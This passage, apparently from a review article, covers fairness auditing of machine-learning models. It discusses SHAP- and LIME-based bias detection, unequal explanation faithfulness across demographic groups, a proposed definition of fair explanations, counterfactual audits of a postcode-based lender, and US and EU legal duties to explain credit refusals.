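| Income | White and Black | 0.61 | 0.57 |
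| Employment | Other and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The attributions determine the predictions, so if the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, the predictions have the same distribution too. But the predictions can have the same distribution in both groups when the attributions don't, as the last three rows show.

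The method can also distinguish a proxy that the model uses from one that is merely in the data. Ferrara created data with three inputs, one correlated with group membership. When the outcome depended on that input, the AUC from SHAP values rose with the correlation. When it didn't, the AUC stayed at about 0.5. A classifier trained on the inputs themselves could still tell the groups apart in that case, so it raised a false alarm.

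Ferrara overstates the result in saying that a classifier that beats chance proves the model treats the groups differently. In one of the thesis's examples, a model adds two inputs. One group tends to have a high value for the first input and the other group for the second, but the totals have the same distribution in both groups. The classifier can tell the groups apart even though the model adds the inputs the same way for everyone. By Ferrara's standard, almost any medical model that uses height would treat men and women unequally. A high AUC shows that the groups differ in inputs the model uses, but someone still has to judge whether those differences are a legitimate basis for the decision.

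A low AUC may only mean that the second classifier is weak. For the same boosted trees, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 depending on the type of second classifier. Logistic regression, which Ferrara used in most of the experiments, could not detect the difference in the coin-toss example, because neither attribution is informative without the other.

In the thesis, replacing SHAP with LIME on the artificial data gave similar AUCs, but they were less stable, and the attributions took much longer to compute. The speed comparison used boosted trees, for which SHAP has a fast algorithm, so the difference may be smaller for other models.

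Another comparison, on census data with linear models, found that interventional and conditional SHAP values gave almost identical AUCs. The second classifier's coefficients were also nearly the same size, which suggests that the two sets of SHAP values hardly differed. The result is therefore little help in cases like the postcode example, where the two differ.

### When explanations are less faithful for some groups

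An explanation method can put a group at a disadvantage if it describes the model less accurately for that group. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a diagnostic model that relies on the name of the hospital. If the explanations reveal this for men but list fever and heart rate for women, doctors will question the predictions for men and accept equally bad ones for women.

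Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often LIME's surrogate predicted the same class as the black box. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, agreement was 21.4 percentage points below average for the worst-served of five racial groups. For a network that predicted income, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points. The worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below average, so it must have made up about two thirds of the data, and an audit that checked only the minority would have missed the problem. The gaps between groups were much smaller for predictions of death in intensive care and of reoffending, at 1.4 and 2.4 points.

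Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap between the two groups for SHAP when they kept all the features. SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction by design, so this result doesn't show that each attribution was right for both groups. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept fewer features, as people usually do to make an explanation readable.

Unequal errors also matter to an auditor who studies the surrogates instead of the model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap in outcomes between two groups, when calculated from the surrogates, differs from the real gap by the difference between the groups' average errors. If the surrogates put the lender's approval rates at 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20%, the gap would appear to be 40 points instead of 60. The errors would still average zero over all applicants, so an overall average would hide the problem.

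Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on three datasets, comparing faithfulness, stability, consistency between reruns and the number of important features across groups. The groups differed significantly in 18.5% of 162 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The figure was 29.6% for SHAP and 11.1% for LIME, which seems to contradict Balagopalan and colleagues' finding that SHAP had the smaller gaps.

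The two studies measured different things. About half of SHAP's significant differences concerned the number of important features. Dai and colleagues don't consider this a problem in itself, because a model may actually use more features for one group. Their main test of faithfulness adds slight noise to all but the top five features and records how much the prediction changes. If the model responds more strongly to small input changes for one group, that group gets a worse score even when the explanations rank the features correctly. Neither study therefore shows which method is fairer in general.

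Some of these disparities arise because the groups have different feature values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found this in explanations written by language models. The models made certain errors regardless of a person's group, but the feature values that triggered those errors were more common in some groups. Hiding group membership from the models would not correct such errors.

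Balagopalan and colleagues gave extra weight to cases that a first surrogate had misclassified. This reduced LIME's gaps in faithfulness between groups for neural networks on three of their four datasets, but gaps of one or two points remained in some cases. Reports on the faithfulness of explanations should therefore give a separate figure for each group.

### A definition of fair explanations

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a general definition. Among people who are alike in every relevant feature, the distribution of explanations should be the same for every group:

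$$P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{rel}=x,\,A=a)=P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{rel}=x,\,A=b)$$

Here E(X) is the explanation, A is the protected trait, a and b are two of its values, and X_rel contains the features relevant to the task, which exclude the trait and its proxies.

Popoola and Sheppard also set out five requirements for explanations. Explanations should apply the same criteria to similar people, stay the same if only the protected trait changes, and have similar distributions across groups. Acting on an explanation should take about the same effort in each group, and all groups should be equally able to understand the explanations. Popoola and Sheppard know of no quantitative measure for the last requirement.

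Under this definition, whether the postcode lender's explanations are fair depends on whether postcode counts as a relevant feature. If it does, applicants with the same postcode get the same interventional explanation, so the explanations are fair. If postcode is a proxy, no relevant features remain, and the comparison is between the whole groups. Postcode has an attribution of +0.5 for 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second, so the explanations are unfair.

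Conditional explanations fail even if postcode is relevant. For refused applicants in the first group, the attribution is −0.65 for postcode and +0.15 for group. For those in the second, it is −0.35 for postcode and −0.15 for group. Using the definition to settle the dispute therefore requires deciding whether the lender may use postcode, and even then the result can depend on the choice of SHAP version.

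Other measures compare particular properties of explanations. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compares how stable they are in each group. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) found that a standard measure of outcome fairness, which compares groups' rates of true and false positives, explained only 5.9% of the variation in how much the groups' explanations differed. This is a reason to measure fairness in both outcomes and explanations, though noisy explanations could also produce such a low figure.

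A model's owner can make explanations look innocent, so an outside auditor should not rely on them alone.

### Measuring outcomes and changing the inputs

An auditor can check whether groups get different outcomes by comparing their approval rates. This requires the decisions and each person's group, but no explanations. In the postcode example, the second group's rate is a quarter of the first's, far below the four-fifths ratio that Ferrara cites as a common threshold. If the auditor also knows which applicants would have repaid, they can compare how often the lender refuses such applicants in each group.

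Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. If a lender gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval and an auditor compares ten people from each of two groups, the approval rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time. Ferrara therefore recommends statistical tests that account for group size rather than a fixed threshold. The auditor also can't tell from a real gap what caused it, so they still have to find out which features the model uses.

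Changing an input and querying the model again gives a more direct answer than an attribution. If the auditor changes the refused applicant's group but keeps the postcode, the output stays at 0. Repeating this test for every applicant would confirm that the lender doesn't use group membership. Changing the postcode to A instead turns the refusal into an approval. Together with the figures on where each group lives, these queries explain the whole gap.

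This test can miss a proxy if another feature carries the same information. Suppose the lender also approved anyone who had gone to school in A. For someone who lives and went to school there, changing either fact alone would not affect the decision, so the auditor should also change suspected proxies together. Even then, the altered application doesn't show what would have happened if the applicant had belonged to the other group. They might have had a different postcode, job and income, and estimating those effects requires assumptions about what causes what.

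Attributions can still help an auditor decide which possible proxies to test first. In Ferrara's income model, for example, education distinguished the groups' attributions much more than weekly working hours did. Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, also conclude that post-hoc explanations can help identify possible bias but need to be combined with fairness-aware or causal methods.

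### Legal duties to give reasons

As of December 2026, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, with no exception for complex models, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars on how to meet this duty in May 2025, including one about complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). A CFPB rule issued in April 2026 states that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). On this reading, approval rates of 80% and 20% would not by themselves break the Act, but courts may disagree (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). In the European Union,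 Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, if the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Refused applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 until then, because it depends on the high-risk category. Neither law requires lenders to use LIME or SHAP.
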